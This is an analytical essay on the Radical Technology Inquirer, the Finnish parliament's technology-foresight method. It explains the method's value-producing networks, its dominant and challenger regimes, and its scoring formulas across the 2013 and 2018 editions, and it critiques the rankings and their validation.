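# The Radical Technology Inquirer and its regimes framework: Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi's method of technology foresight

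## What the method is for and how it divides society into regimes

The Radical Technology Inquirer is a method of technology foresight, the systematic study of where technology may lead. Its users collect news of scientific and technical advances and sort it into 100 groups of emerging technology. They then estimate how each group could change 20 basic functions of society, such as transport, food supply and health care, over about 20 years. The futurist Risto Linturi and the futures researcher Osmo Kuusi developed the method for the Committee for the Future of Finland's parliament. Toni Ahlqvist, of the Finnish research centre VTT, joined them for the first report.

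The Committee dates from 1993, has 17 members of parliament and seldom handles bills. The Committee for the Future's *Agenda 2030 reports and future reports in the parliamentary term 2015–2018* (2019) describes it as a think tank on long-term questions that answers the government's reports on the future and orders foresight research. The Committee commissioned the Inquirer in 2012. Ville Vähämäki, the MP who chaired its section on radical technologies, wanted a list of promising technologies that the Committee could regularly update and prioritise. He complained that hardly anyone could explain why one technology outranked another on the many existing lists, and that these lists mixed laboratory ideas with products close to market (preface carried over from the Finnish original in Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, *100 opportunities for Finland and the world*, 2015). Kuusi first reviewed how foresight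 organisations abroad approached the task, and work on the tool itself began in spring 2013.

The first edition was Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist's *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* (2013). Linturi (2016) followed up on its technologies in *Technological change 2013–2016*, and Linturi and Kuusi (2018) rebuilt the method for a second full edition, *Societal transformation 2018–2037*. Studies of genetic engineering, the pandemic and sustainable development followed in 2020 and 2021, according to *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a web page from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessors. A journal article set out the methodology in 2022. Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues (2025) tried generative AI on one technology in *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's*, and Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) extended its use to all 100 technologies in *Societal transformations 2026*.

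### Why the method covers every sector at once

A technology often matures in one sector and has its largest effect in another. The 2022 article *Radical Technology Inquirer*, by Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, uses the lithium battery as an example. The battery became credible in cars only after the mobile phone industry had given it a major boost, and more recently it became credible as storage for power grids. An analyst who followed only the car industry would have seen the change late.

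The article offers an economic explanation. Companies first invest where switching costs and quality requirements are low, or where the technology is very valuable to the buyer. Solar panels flew on spacecraft while they were still far too expensive to produce electricity on the ground. Once the first sector has paid for research and factories, the remaining investment may be small enough for other sectors to adopt the technology. Similarly, a legislature may change a rule for one industry, and the main effect may be in another.

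This matters to a parliament because roads, grids and buildings last for decades. Future cars may spend less time parked, and they may need charging and store electricity for the grid while parked. A city that plans its streets using only a transport forecast will miss some of these changes.

Linturi and colleagues argue that existing methods serve such decisions badly. Diffusion models, which project how an innovation spreads through a population, rely on the innovation changing little between its first users and its last, which is a poor assumption over 20 years. Technology roadmaps, which lay out the steps towards a product or capability, suit a single organisation or sometimes a sector. TechCast, a project that pools expert forecasts, is closest to the Inquirer in scope, but its experts judge technologies one at a time, each along an S-shaped adoption curve. Linturi and colleagues object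 that this leaves no transparent way to account for how technologies affect one another, and that it gives too little weight to the inertia and interests of the people now in charge.

The objection to TechCast partly applies to the Inquirer too, because its scores still depend on the expert judgement of two people, Linturi and Kuusi, although they publish their criteria and sources. The article also acknowledges that the method does not trace step by step how technologies and social functions shape each other. For example, if the lithium battery were new today, the Inquirer could record that it mattered to communication, transport and energy, but it would not show that phones had to come first.

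### Networks, goals and the two regimes

The basic unit is the value-producing network, which consists of one function of society and everyone who helps to serve it. The passenger transport network, for example, includes carmakers, bus companies, drivers and passengers. An organisation can belong to several networks. A hospital treats people, but it also houses, feeds and protects them.

A prime goal defines each network. For passenger transport, the goal is to move people from one place to another. Each network also has moderating values, which are the qualities people want in how the goal is reached. For passenger transport, these are comfort, safety, reasonable cost and freedom of choice. Moderating values matter a great deal in judging whether a change is plausible, because people will not widely adopt a new system that frightens them or that they can't afford.

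Two regimes then describe two ways of reaching the same goal. The dominant regime is the present way, which relies on mature technologies, in this case private cars with a driver and public transport. The challenger regime is an imagined alternative that emerging technologies would make possible, such as driverless vehicles that people use as a service. Linturi and colleagues call it a transformation when the challenger becomes dominant. They assume the two will coexist by 2037, the end of the period the 2018 edition covers.

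The method lists technologies as anticipated radical technologies, each of which is a group of technical solutions, any of which could remove the same bottleneck. One such group is "Autonomous cars and trucks". A driverless vehicle must also locate itself and model its surroundings in real time, but these two abilities have their own entries because they have uses outside transport. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity, but they are in separate groups because different obstacles hold them back.

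Electric cars show why the regime is a more useful unit than the device. They support the challenger regime, but they have also become compatible with the roads, rules and habits of the dominant one. A household can replace its petrol car with an electric one, and its members can still drive themselves to work. Rising sales of electric cars are therefore weak evidence that the passenger transport regime is changing.

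The article describes all 20 networks in these terms. Four more of them, in condensed form:

| Network | Prime goal | Some moderating values | Dominant regime | Challenger regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustenance (food) | Intake of energy and necessary nutrients | Healthy, secure, economical, enjoyable | Agriculture, food industry, distribution channels | Urban agriculture, local robotic food preparation |
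| Built environment | Spaces and routes for people's activities and mobility | Location and conditions that meet demand, cost-efficiency | Traditional construction and maintenance | Robotised construction and maintenance |
| Proficiency and its proof (learning) | Skills that meet demand, and demonstrations of them | Recognisable proficiency, sense-making, skills of method | Educational institutions and qualifications, learning on the job | Independent and flipped learning, AI, demonstrations of skill |
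| Health care | A healthy life with a functioning body and mind | Well-being and beauty for as long as possible | Health care system, general recommendations | Self-diagnostics, gamification, individual nutrition |

("Flipped" learning means that students study the material on their own and use class time to practise.)

The challengers differ considerably in how much they would change. Robots on a building site change who does the work, while self-diagnostics would move part of medicine out of the clinic and shift responsibility to the patient. In about half of the 20 networks, including energy, manufacturing, trade, security and trust, the challenger moves a function away from central institutions towards individuals, peers or local production. This pattern may well reflect where technology leads, but it may also reflect a preference for decentralisation among the people who drew up the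 list. The framework has no built-in way to distinguish between these explanations.

Linturi's (2018) slides for the Committee include a fuller description, a draft page on energy that contrasts a regime of centralised energy sources, balancing power and the distribution grid with one of renewables, distributed production and storage. The page also lists the values that favour each regime. Regional equality and access to the grid as a right favour the centralised regime, while independence, concern for nature and a willingness to experiment favour the distributed one. It then lists obstacles, including the convenience of the wall socket, consumers' reluctance to invest and tight regulation of the grid. It ends with proposals legislators can use, such as allowing neighbours to trade electricity and letting small local grids operate outside the main network.

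The terminology has changed over the years, and the reports' titles can mislead. The titles of the 2018 and 2026 editions refer to "20 regimes", but each edition contains 20 networks, and the 2022 article gives each network two regimes, which makes 40. The 2013 edition also had 20 networks but did not yet contrast two regimes, and it named most networks after the change its authors expected. Passenger transport was called "Automation of passenger vehicle traffic", and food was called "Local or functional food". These names made it impossible to discuss the function without accepting the forecast. The later edition separated the goal from the expected way of reaching it, which is probably the most important conceptual correction in the method's history.

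### What the regimes owe to Frank Geels

The idea of a regime comes from the innovation scholar Frank Geels's multi-level perspective, a theory of technological change. Geels (2004) recommended it for analysing long-term dynamics and shifts from one socio-technical system to another. A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

The theory has three levels. Niches are sheltered settings, such as laboratories or small specialised markets, where new technologies can develop before they can compete. The regime is the established set of rules that keeps practice stable, including engineers' routines, shared beliefs, users' habits, regulations and contracts. The landscape consists of outside conditions and events that neither level controls, from slow economic trends to wars and pandemics. In a typical transition, niche innovations gradually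 link up, pressure from the landscape weakens the regime, and the innovations break through or merge with the existing regime.

For Geels, a regime is a set of rules in force, and researchers have used the concept mainly to explain past transitions. Linturi and Kuusi instead treat both regimes in the Inquirer as "images of future", with the dominant one representing business as usual and the challenger representing radical change. Only pioneers live under the challenger regime so far, so it has few settled rules to study.

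Linturi and Kuusi also applied Geels's model to every societal function at once, whereas earlier forward-looking work had usually covered a single system such as energy or transport. Vähämäki stresses this in his preface to the 2018 report, saying he knows of no one else who had tried it. He also considers that the report improved on the model "to some extent".

The method achieves that breadth by leaving out detail. Geels had called for more research on how regimes influence one another and how niche innovations interact. Linturi and colleagues answer that such interactions cannot be followed 20 years ahead, because the structures in which they would take place do not exist yet. So they record how mature a technology is, what bottleneck it removes, and how much interest and funding it attracts, but not the particular setting in which it is developing. This seems reasonable for a survey of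 100 technologies, but it omits the account of how an established order gives way, which is what made the theory explanatory. Lists of obstacles like the one on Linturi's energy page restore some of that account.

The method covers the landscape, Geels's third level, less well, since neither the impact scores nor the maturity levels include outside shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic or the crisis in Ukraine. The pandemic suddenly made distance learning necessary while the 2022 article was under review, and the authors added a footnote to say that power structures in education were shifting. They also thought the crisis in Ukraine was speeding up change in energy supply.

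### How well the division holds

Linturi arrived at the 20 functions by starting from an intuitive list and comparing it with industrial classifications and directories like the Yellow Pages, including listings of charities and associations. He assigned every type of organisation to the goal it mainly serves. The church, for instance, went under the provision of meaning in life. When a type fitted nowhere, he created a new network, but he tried to keep the number low, and each network had to hold a significant number of organisation types. He stopped when every type had a place. Outside experts later examined the overall structure in two workshops.

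Linturi and colleagues checked the coverage of the 20 networks against eight dimensions of well-being proposed by the commission on measuring economic performance and social progress, chaired by the economist Joseph Stiglitz: material living standards, health, education, personal activities including work, political voice, social connections, the environment, and insecurity. They say the networks cover all eight.

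For most of the eight, a matching network is easy to find, but the environment has none. No network has the state of nature as its prime goal, and it comes in only through moderating values, such as the wish for "minimal negative impacts" in the supply of materials. Technologies that would restore a lake or protect a species therefore have no obvious place in the framework. The 2021 study on sustainable development partly made up for this by comparing the challenger regimes with the United Nations' development goals.

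The directories cover only activities that people have already organised, and they describe a particular kind of society. The 2013 edition states that its "global" networks were chosen from a Western perspective familiar to Finns, and the 2022 article claims coverage only for a typical Western society. The article fairly describes the whole procedure as a creative process rather than a formal method.

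Holding the goals fixed creates a harder problem. Under the article's rule, a network qualifies only if there are good reasons to believe that its prime goal and moderating values will remain real goals for 20 years. The method could hardly work without a rule like this, since serving the same goal is what makes two regimes, or two editions, comparable. The assumption looks safe for goals such as eating or staying healthy.

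But it hides one kind of change, in which a technology makes a goal less important instead of serving it better. Virtual reality glasses might lead people to spend more time on immaterial goods, so that fewer physical goods need moving. The logistics network leaves out this effect because its goal is to move goods. Linturi and Kuusi acknowledge that what people pursue depends on the available means as well as on needs, that the relative importance of the networks will change, and that a later edition may have to add or remove some. Their diagram includes a spare network, "Wasteland", for needs that might emerge, such as arranging human life on Mars. Researchers at VTT and Hanken met a related problem in a project for the Finnish Prime Minister's Office. According to Hanken School of Economics' *Study*, no fixed list of services or infrastructure can define which functions are critical to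 society. The researchers were asking a different question, but their finding is a reason not to treat the 20 networks as permanent.

The choice of a single challenger is more open to dispute. Vasamo (2015), who had co-edited the English version of the first edition, credited that edition with a wide scope of possible paths to different futures in *The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) tool for technology anticipation and evaluation*. The scope is wide across functions, but within each function the later editions offer only one alternative to the present.

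The workshops and discussions produced a strong consensus on the alternative for most networks. Food was the exception. The candidates included local production with robotised preparation and fully robotised farming in the countryside. The authors also mention a somewhat less credible future in which packaged fresh food keeps for a long time at room temperature, and cheap transport and storage let distant producers undercut local growers and, in many places, national ones. They chose local production because it "more clearly deviates from the dominant regime".

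That reason concerns presentation, not likelihood. If anything, a future further from the present needs more things to change before it can arrive. The choice also affects the scoring, because from 2018 the highest impact scores go to technologies that enable the challenger regime. If robotised countryside farming had been the challenger, some technologies in the food network would have scored differently on the same evidence.

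The authors reply that a challenger regime is an image to reason with, not a prediction. Legislators can use it as a point of reference for considering what would have to change in law, skills and infrastructure if society went this way, and who would resist. Linturi and colleagues write that no complex scenario can be relied on as it stands as a basis for policy, and they leave it to politicians to decide whether to speed a transformation up or slow it down. This answers the complaint that urban farming may never feed Helsinki, but the method still involves some forecasting. A network counts as plausibly defined only if its challenger is likely to gain plausibility over the next 20 years and the enabling technologies are likely to mature. Judging this means forecasting the direction of change, if not its date or extent, and for food the authors made that forecast after setting aside a rival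 that they also found credible.

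## The 2013 edition and the first check on its ranking

Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist asked the public to suggest promising technologies as candidates for the first edition. In March 2013 the project opened a Finnish-language Facebook group for these suggestions and for web sources about the technologies. Linturi and colleagues report in the English edition that about 600 people registered and about 100 were active. Linturi moderated the group with Olli Hietanen, the Committee's permanent expert. Linturi later explained that anyone could join, but at first members could only comment on the moderators' posts.

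The authors chose the 100 technologies themselves. A candidate had to matter to many value-producing networks or be crucial to a few. Its principle had to have been proved in a scientific publication, and the authors had to expect the technology to be on the market by 2020 and widely influential by 2030.

### How the scoring worked

Each technology received 25 values. Twenty were impact scores, one for each network. A technology scored 1 if it would add some value to the network, 3 if that value could reach tens of millions of euros in an economy of Finland's size, 5 if it could exceed a hundred million, and 10 if it could exceed a billion. A technology could get the same scores without that monetary value if it broadly affected people's everyday lives. The top score of 20 went to technologies without which the network's expected development could not happen.

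The other five values describe how ready the technology is, and how ready Finland is to profit from it:

| Factor | Range | What earns the points |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | 1–4 | 1 for a peer-reviewed result, 2 for a prototype, 3 for prototypes at several well-funded organisations, 4 for a product on a growing market |
| Scientific promise | 0–2 | The amount of research that advances the technology |
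| Global R&D | 0–1 | Widespread product development by companies, public bodies or hobbyists |
| Finnish competence | 0–1 | Significant research or development skills in Finland |
| Finnish market access | 0–3 | 1 for a clear link to customers who could use it, 2 if it fits products Finland already sells, 3 if Finland also has a strong position in that market |

The three authors and Hietanen agreed on the 2,000 impact scores, which Linturi and colleagues call "ad hoc judgments", in face-to-face sessions. Linturi and Kuusi supplied the other 500 values. They judged scientific promise mainly from maps of active research fields from NISTEP, a Japanese government institute for science policy. Market access was harder to judge because Finnish export statistics list countries and product groups but not types of customer.

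The introduction to the English edition gives a simplified formula, which multiplies the sum of the impact scores by the sum of the other five values. Its final chapter adds that maturity has double weight within the second sum. The Finnish edition's point totals show how the authors did this. Several totals end in a half, which is impossible if every weight is a whole number. Maturity must therefore have counted in full and the other four factors at half:

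Total = (sum of 20 impact scores) × (maturity + ½ × (scientific promise + global R&D + Finnish competence + Finnish market access))

Linturi and colleagues gave routine DNA sequencing, for example, 258 points in the Finnish edition. It was already on a growing market, so its maturity was 4. It got the full 2 points for scientific promise and 1 for market access because its export prospects were narrow. Global R&D and Finnish competence could each add at most 1 point. If they added one point in total, the second bracket is 4 + ½ × (2 + 1 + 1) = 6, and the impact scores must add up to 43, since 43 × 6 = 258. If they added no points or two, the bracket would be 5.5 or 6.5, and 258 is not a whole multiple of either. The English edition links DNA sequencing to 14 networks, so its impact score averaged about 3 points per network.

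### What came out on top

The authors produced two rankings, one for Finland and one global, in which both Finnish factors are zero. These are the ten leading technologies for Finland:

| Rank for Finland | Technology | Points | Global rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open data and big data | 445.5 | 2 |
| 2 | Freely organised remote work and online organisations | 412.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Augmented reality glasses | 390.5 | 4 |
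| 4 | Gamification | 384 | 6 |
| 5 | Extremely dense processors | 370 | 1 |
| 6 | Schools in the cloud | 325 | 5 |
| 7 | Self-driving car | 325 | 10 |
| 8 | Biochips and biosensors for fast, cheap diagnosis | 324.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 3D printing of goods | 312 | 9 |
| 10 | Cloud computing | 308 | 8 |

The global and Finnish lists are similar at the top, but Finnish strengths could raise lower-ranked technologies by many places. Wireless transmission at 2.5 terabits per second ranked 49th globally and 29th for Finland, although it existed only as a laboratory prototype.

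Each quarter of the Finnish ranking received a star rating, from four stars for the first 25 to one star for the last. The borders between the quarters mean little, since the 25th technology had 208 points and the 26th had 204. Linturi and colleagues warn that many three-star technologies are barely less important than the four-star ones.

Impact counts for far more than readiness in this formula, because the readiness bracket ranges only from 1 to 7.5, while the totals run from 3 to 445.5. The impact scale also favours technologies that affect several networks. A technology worth tens of millions of euros in each of four networks gets 12 points, while one worth over a billion in a single network gets 10.

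The authors wanted to favour technologies that affect many networks. They point out that the internet was not strictly necessary to any one network, yet it changed the world because it affected all of them. They gave four stars to "material radar", a group of sensors for identifying substances, because it would be useful in so many networks. Radical life extension got two stars, since even a solution found by 2020 would hardly have had time to alter society by 2030. Both results make sense given the method's aims, but for a reader who cares most about large effects in one field, the scores for that network are more useful than the totals.

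The score of 20 is more problematic because it depends on the change the authors expected in each network, which they often wrote into the network's name. For example, a self-driving car is obviously necessary for "Automation of passenger vehicle traffic", but less obviously necessary for transporting people.

The authors chose the weights by intuition and invited readers to try others. They thought the ranking was fairly insensitive to disagreement about individual scores. That is plausible for a technology with points in 14 networks, but less plausible for one that gets most of its total from a single score of 20, or if all four evaluators shared a bias.

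The Finnish edition ends with advice to policymakers. Linturi and colleagues wanted public bodies to become more demanding customers, because suppliers who proposed something new under the existing tendering practice risked having the idea passed on to competitors. They also wanted routine experiments with new technology, including ones that required a change in the law, and a review of legislation to remove obstacles to the leading technologies sooner than other countries did. Little of this advice depends on the exact ranking, and it would be much the same if material radar and life extension changed places.

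Linturi wrote in 2016 that many topics from the report had since advanced in government and that some had led to regulatory changes. The report may have helped, but the order of events doesn't show how much.

### Vasamo's quality analysis

In 2015 Vasamo, then at Aalto University, examined the method using new quality criteria for futures research. She was an insider, since Kuusi, her co-editor on the English edition, had written the criteria with the researchers Cuhls and Steinmüller.

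Part of the analysis is about the process, including its objectives, scope and choice of methods. The rest applies six criteria to the results. Four concern whether a study covers a wide range of relevant futures, picks out the important ones, fits the known facts causally and explains many facts with few scenarios. The other two concern how many users understand the results and how well.

Vasamo found the Inquirer quite strong on the first four. Its 100 groups cover several hundred individual technologies, and the values for maturity, research and product development connect the imagined futures to present facts. She rated it lower on the last two. The results came as a long report and a spreadsheet, and readers had to ask the authors for the spreadsheet. But she said that readers seriously interested in the subject would get a very thorough view from it.

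Vasamo's favourable findings are hard to interpret because she applied the criteria to one study, whereas Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller designed them to show which of two studies serves the same customers better. She bases her case for causal grounding on the authors' descriptions of the technologies behind each future and the obstacles in the way. These descriptions show that the authors thought about causes, but not whether they got them right. She expected repeated editions to help settle that question.

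Vasamo notes that using Facebook might have excluded experts without a profile and let in uninformed opinions, and that holding the discussion in Finnish might have excluded other important contributors. Members mostly used their own names, whereas Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi had found in an earlier study that anonymous participants produce more varied material. Vasamo suggests an anonymous platform, possibly supported by technology scouts, whom large companies employ to look for new developments. For the scoring, she recommends more outside experts, for example in a Delphi panel, where experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of others. She would also involve decision-makers at this stage and present the results more visually.

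Vasamo also worried that an undirected search would follow the crowd's personal interests and miss whole areas. The moderators' interests may have been an equally large risk, because members could at first only respond to what Linturi and Hietanen had posted, and a technology that nobody raised had little chance of being scored.

### The 2016 follow-up

Vähämäki had expected the list to go out of date within a year, and the Committee wanted to know how its assessments changed over time. Linturi did the first check. By February 2016 the Facebook group had 1,660 members, and 132 people had contributed the roughly 1,000 news items he used. He also searched for progress on the original 100 technologies and found some advances the group had missed.

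Linturi rated how far each technology had progressed since 2013 and averaged the ratings for each quarter of the Finnish ranking:

| Rank in 2013 | Average rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

Eighteen of the top 25 had made significant progress. The fastest included DNA sequencing, biochips, self-driving cars, solar energy and the 3D printing of goods. By Linturi's count, the top quarter contained as many fast-moving technologies as the other three quarters combined.

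Seven of the top 25 technologies, however, had not advanced significantly, while several far down the list had moved quickly. Repairing and regrowing human organs, ranked 75th, was among the fastest. The 3D printing of buildings (57th) and life extension (56th) also did well. The most striking case was the vactrain, a train that runs in a tube with almost no air. It had ranked 99th for Finland, with 20 points, but by 2016 a test track for the related Hyperloop was under construction in California.

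Other developments were missing from the list, and Linturi proposed new categories for blockchain, the internet of things, indoor farming under LED light, robots that converse and write, and general artificial intelligence. The 2013 edition did include speech recognition, pattern recognition and predictive analytics, so it had covered some of the components of AI. The averages measure only how well the edition ranked the technologies it included, so omissions do not affect them.

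### How much the follow-up proves

Vähämäki called the result the key finding of the 2016 report and wrote that the model could predict the speed and probability of technological progress. Linturi was more careful. He considered it a remarkable success and "neither obvious nor trivial", but granted that it was in a way unsurprising because the formula already includes maturity and development activity.

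This is a serious limitation because a technology with several well-funded developers or a growing market in 2013 was likely to make news by 2016, whatever its effect on society. Linturi thought the breadth of potential benefits was the more probable explanation, since a technology blocked in one network still has other routes to success. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing progress with the impact scores and with the readiness values separately, because the averages are for the combined ranking.

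When Linturi removed the two Finnish factors, the gap between the top and bottom quarters grew slightly. This is consistent with a sound model. Finland's export connections should have little influence on how fast a technology advances worldwide, so leaving them out should improve the prediction.

The larger problem is that Linturi helped make the forecast, moderated the group that supplied the evidence and then rated the progress, knowing which technologies he had ranked highly. "Significant progress" is a loose standard, and even an honest rater who has argued that a technology is important will tend to notice its advances. The top and bottom quarters differed by 0.88, so even a modest bias of this kind could account for a good part of the result.

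Three years is also a short time to test a forecast for 2030. In 2016, a burst of construction and publicity made the vactrain's low rank look like a mistake, but no commercial line has opened since. An early check can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. The 2013 edition cited experts and carmakers who expected driverless traffic to be ready for mass production by 2020. Linturi was right that self-driving cars had progressed quickly by 2016, but they had not reached mass production by 2020.

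An independent test would need raters who had no part in the forecast and did not know the ranks. They would decide in advance what counts as progress, such as sales, prices or changes in the law, and look for important technologies both on and off the list. They would also compare the ranking with a simple rule, such as ordering the technologies by maturity alone. If that rule predicted the speed of progress equally well, the 2,000 impact scores would have added nothing to the prediction.

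The scores could still be valuable for their main purpose, estimating effects on society. The 2013 edition is unusually easy to test on this because it attaches sums of money to the scores. Around 2030, economists could estimate whether a technology with 10 points in a network had been worth a billion euros to Finland. This would be laborious, and they would have to judge how much of the benefit came from that technology rather than others.

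Linturi also found that the descriptions of the networks gave evaluators too little help, so a score depended too much on one person's ability to understand and remember what each technology could do. This criticism weakens his own favourable result. Some readers had also found the network names misleading. He proposed neutral names such as "Passenger traffic" and "Nutrition", and a more systematic description of each network based on Geels's concept of the regime. Both ideas shaped the 2018 edition.

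The 2013 edition gave all 20 networks equal weight. Linturi considered this acceptable for Finland and similar Western countries, partly because the authors had split the largest areas of society into several networks. A country that depended heavily on farming would need different weights, which he suggested setting with a Delphi panel or national economic statistics.

### The European Commission's adaptation

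The European Commission started its own version, the Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer (RIBRI), in summer 2017 in connection with its research programme Horizon 2020. According to a 2022 article by Linturi and colleagues, the project used the 2013 edition as its starting point and was meant to "Europeanise" it. RIBRI kept the format of 100 entries but changed the methods to suit different aims. Its final report, *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future*, appeared in June 2019.

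RIBRI gathered most of its material in autumn 2017 and spring 2018, before the second Finnish edition was available. The two projects therefore revised the 2013 method in parallel, and the Commission's team could not use the redesigned scoring. Writing in Finnish, Kuusi later made a preliminary comparison of RIBRI and the 2018 edition from the perspective of the future of work. The 2022 article defers a fuller comparison.

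The Commission's interest shows that the approach appealed to a policymaking body outside Finland. But RIBRI doesn't provide the missing test of the 2013 ranking, because its aim was to identify new breakthroughs, not to check how the earlier forecasts had turned out.

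## The 2018 edition and how it scores disruptive potential

The second full edition kept the format of 100 technologies and 20 networks but changed most of the scoring. Linturi and Kuusi lengthened the maturity scale, tied the highest impact scores to the challenger regimes and removed the two Finnish factors from the formula. In his preface, Vähämäki explains that the Committee now also wanted 100 legislative objectives and 100 future professions. Hearings with trade unions, ministries and research institutes therefore replaced the earlier questions about export markets. Linturi and Kuusi ended up with 200 professions. Linturi's draft page on energy, for example, lists the local energy installer and the off-grid maintenance inspector.

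### From news links to 2,000 scores

The evidence again came from the Facebook group, which by then had up to 2,600 members. Every new discussion had to start with a link to news of a breakthrough or a major advance. Linturi and colleagues report that the authors selected 1,600 links suggested by 213 people, 26 of them women. Nearly all the contributors were Finnish, but the links led to about 400 sources around the world, mostly in English. The authors often preferred popular science articles to the original papers because the articles were easier to read and obtain. They checked the facts where necessary.

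Linturi and Kuusi had learned from the 2013 edition that a small group has a limited view, and they relied on constant monitoring of science news to catch unexpected discoveries. Monitoring does more to catch surprises than to offset the shared interests of a self-selected group. According to Fraunhofer ISI's *RIBRI*, the European Commission's version of the Inquirer used a semi-automated search instead.

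Linturi and Kuusi sorted the links into ten broad groups and then into 100 anticipated radical technologies. Each technology needed a recent breakthrough or clear signs of spreading on the market, and a function that could be mature and influential by 2037. The boundaries between technologies changed from one edition to the next. For example, big data was a single entry in 2013, but they later split it into several because the greatest unused potential had shifted from collecting data to processing it.

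Each technology then received one of seven maturity levels:

| Level | What developers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | A published theoretical model shows that the principle is possible |
| 2 | Credible laboratory tests confirm it in the relevant application |
| 3 | A laboratory prototype works, but cost or durability is still a problem |
| 4 | A working prototype meets the requirements for commercial production |
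| 5 | Several well-funded companies are developing a production version, or one is close to finishing |
| 6 | Customers are receiving growing numbers of products, and prices should fall considerably |
| 7 | Competing products are on the market, demand is rising and companies are financing further growth |

The authors considered NASA's well-known readiness scale but found that it paid too little attention to funding and market interest.

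Next came the weak signals, one sentence for each pairing of a technology with a network. For speech recognition in logistics, the sentence was that a delivery robot could converse with customers and act as a shop. Where the authors found no tangible evidence of an effect, the pairing got 0 points and no sentence. Linturi and Kuusi scored the rest by these criteria:

| Points | Effect of the matured technology on the network | Money per person per year | Or time |
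|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concrete benefits that make it worth using | No threshold | No threshold |
| 3 | Tangible effect on the goal | €2–20 | 1–10 hours a year |
| 5 | Significant effect on the goal | €20–200 | 10–100 hours a year |
| 10 | Enables the challenger regime, as one option among others | Over €200 | Weekly effect on at least one person in ten |
| 20 | Is a necessary, irreplaceable part of the challenger regime | Over €200 | Weekly effect on at least one person in ten |

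The thresholds are averages for the developed world, and the evaluators used whichever measure gave the larger effect. The 2018 report itself gave the monetary amounts as totals for the Finnish economy. With about 5.5 million Finns, €200 a head comes to €1.1 billion, close to the €1 billion that earned 10 points in 2013.

The time measure is new. At scores of 3 and 5 points, one hour counts for as much as €2, which may be reasonable for an extra hour with a game but is very little for an hour saved commuting. The measure is generous in covering any change in how people spend their time, so it favours consumer technologies that people use for many hours.

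Harmful effects also earn points. Ray guns, for example, got 1 point in logistics because they could disrupt traffic. A high score therefore means that a technology could greatly change a network, whether or not people would welcome the change.

Members of the Facebook group and invited experts then reviewed the draft scores. Finnish innovation organisations chose 88 experts, 42 women and 46 men, for 12 workshops, two on the overall structure and ten on the individual networks. If the ten divided the work evenly, each had two networks and 200 scores to consider, too many to discuss one by one. After the reviews, Linturi and Kuusi set the final scores.

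### What the formula rewards

The formula is simpler than in 2013:

Anticipated total value = (sum of 20 impact scores) × maturity level

These are the ten highest results, as Linturi and colleagues give them:

| Rank | Technology | Impact sum | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| 2 | Autonomous cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 |
| 3 | Environment scanning and positioning | 93 | 7 | 651 |
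| 4 | AI performing local work globally | 159 | 4 | 636 |
| 5 | DNA reading and writing | 90 | 7 | 630 |
| 6 | Rapid development of solar cells | 84 | 7 | 588 |
| 7 | Commercial platforms for the sharing economy | 97 | 6 | 582 |
| 8 | Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 93 | 6 | 558 |
| 9 | Real-time 3D modelling of the environment | 90 | 6 | 540 |
| 10 | Material scanner | 103 | 5 | 515 |

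Neural networks scored highest by a wide margin and are the only technology in the table with points in all 20 networks. They scored 20 in four of them: automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures.

Maturity has a large effect on the ranking. Environment scanning came third and AI performing local work globally came fourth, although the AI had 66 more impact points. Scanning was already on a competitive market, while AI of this kind was at the prototype stage. Similarly, radical growth in computing power, at maturity level 4, ranks only 14th in the full list on Linturi's slides, although its 110 impact points exceed those of seven technologies in the top ten.

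A technology can also score highly by affecting many networks. Cloud computing got 10 points in exchange and between 1 and 5 in 13 other networks, for a sum of 57. Curing and preventing dementia got 20 in health care, 10 in existential meaning and small scores in seven others, for a sum of 44. Breadth therefore gave cloud computing a lead of about 30%. Multiplying the sums by maturity level, 7 for cloud computing and 3 for dementia, made that lead threefold, with final scores of 399 and 132.

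Linturi and colleagues defend this order, which a health minister would find strange, by returning to the example of the internet, as it stood in 1993. Its applications were immature, but an evaluator could have seen some use for it almost everywhere. They estimate that it would have received between 1 and 5 points in most networks and a high overall score. They also argue that technologies with many possible markets attract steadier investment, and that the most transformative technologies are those that become free or affordable, not necessarily those with the highest economic value.

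The example supports adding up impacts across networks, but not multiplying them by maturity. If the internet's low maturity in 1993 means level 3 or below, then even 5 points in every network would have produced at most 100 × 3 = 300. The 25th technology in 2018 had 360, so the formula would have left the internet out of the top quarter, even though Linturi and Kuusi designed the scoring with it in mind.

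### How far the scores can bear the arithmetic

Linturi and Kuusi acknowledge the strong role of two people as a limitation. They argue that a separate panel for each network would be worse, because 5 points in health care has to mean the same as 5 points in logistics, and two people who go through everything can at least keep the scale consistent. No expert knows the technological opportunities in every sector, and panels would need unrealistic amounts of time to learn them.

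That is a good argument against 20 separate panels, but not against checks that take less work. Linturi and Kuusi could each have scored the pairings separately and published how often they agreed, or asked outsiders to rescore a random sample.

Some published scores suggest such a check would be worthwhile. On Linturi's slides, 3D printing with cultured tissue gets 5 points in health care for replacing damaged organs, 5 in food for giving cultured meat a pleasant texture, and 3 in experiences for making dodo steaks. The criteria can explain the low score for organs, since 10 or 20 points require a contribution to the challenger regime, which in health care consists of self-diagnostics, gamification and individual nutrition. But they don't seem to explain why curing dementia got 20, since a cure, though enormously valuable, isn't an irreplaceable part of that regime.

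Using one maturity level for all networks causes a different distortion. Linturi and colleagues give the example of augmented reality glasses, which were close to ready for remote maintenance work but much less ready for entertainment, because they were expensive and bulky and lacked applications. They chose a single level because of limited resources, and they argue that funding for one use usually advances the others.

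This can change a technology's ranking. Environment scanning gets 40 of its 93 impact points from passenger transport and logistics, where its value depends on autonomous vehicles. Those vehicles were at level 5, but the formula multiplies the 40 points by 7. Multiplying them by 5 instead would cut the total from 651 to 571 and move environment scanning from third place to seventh.

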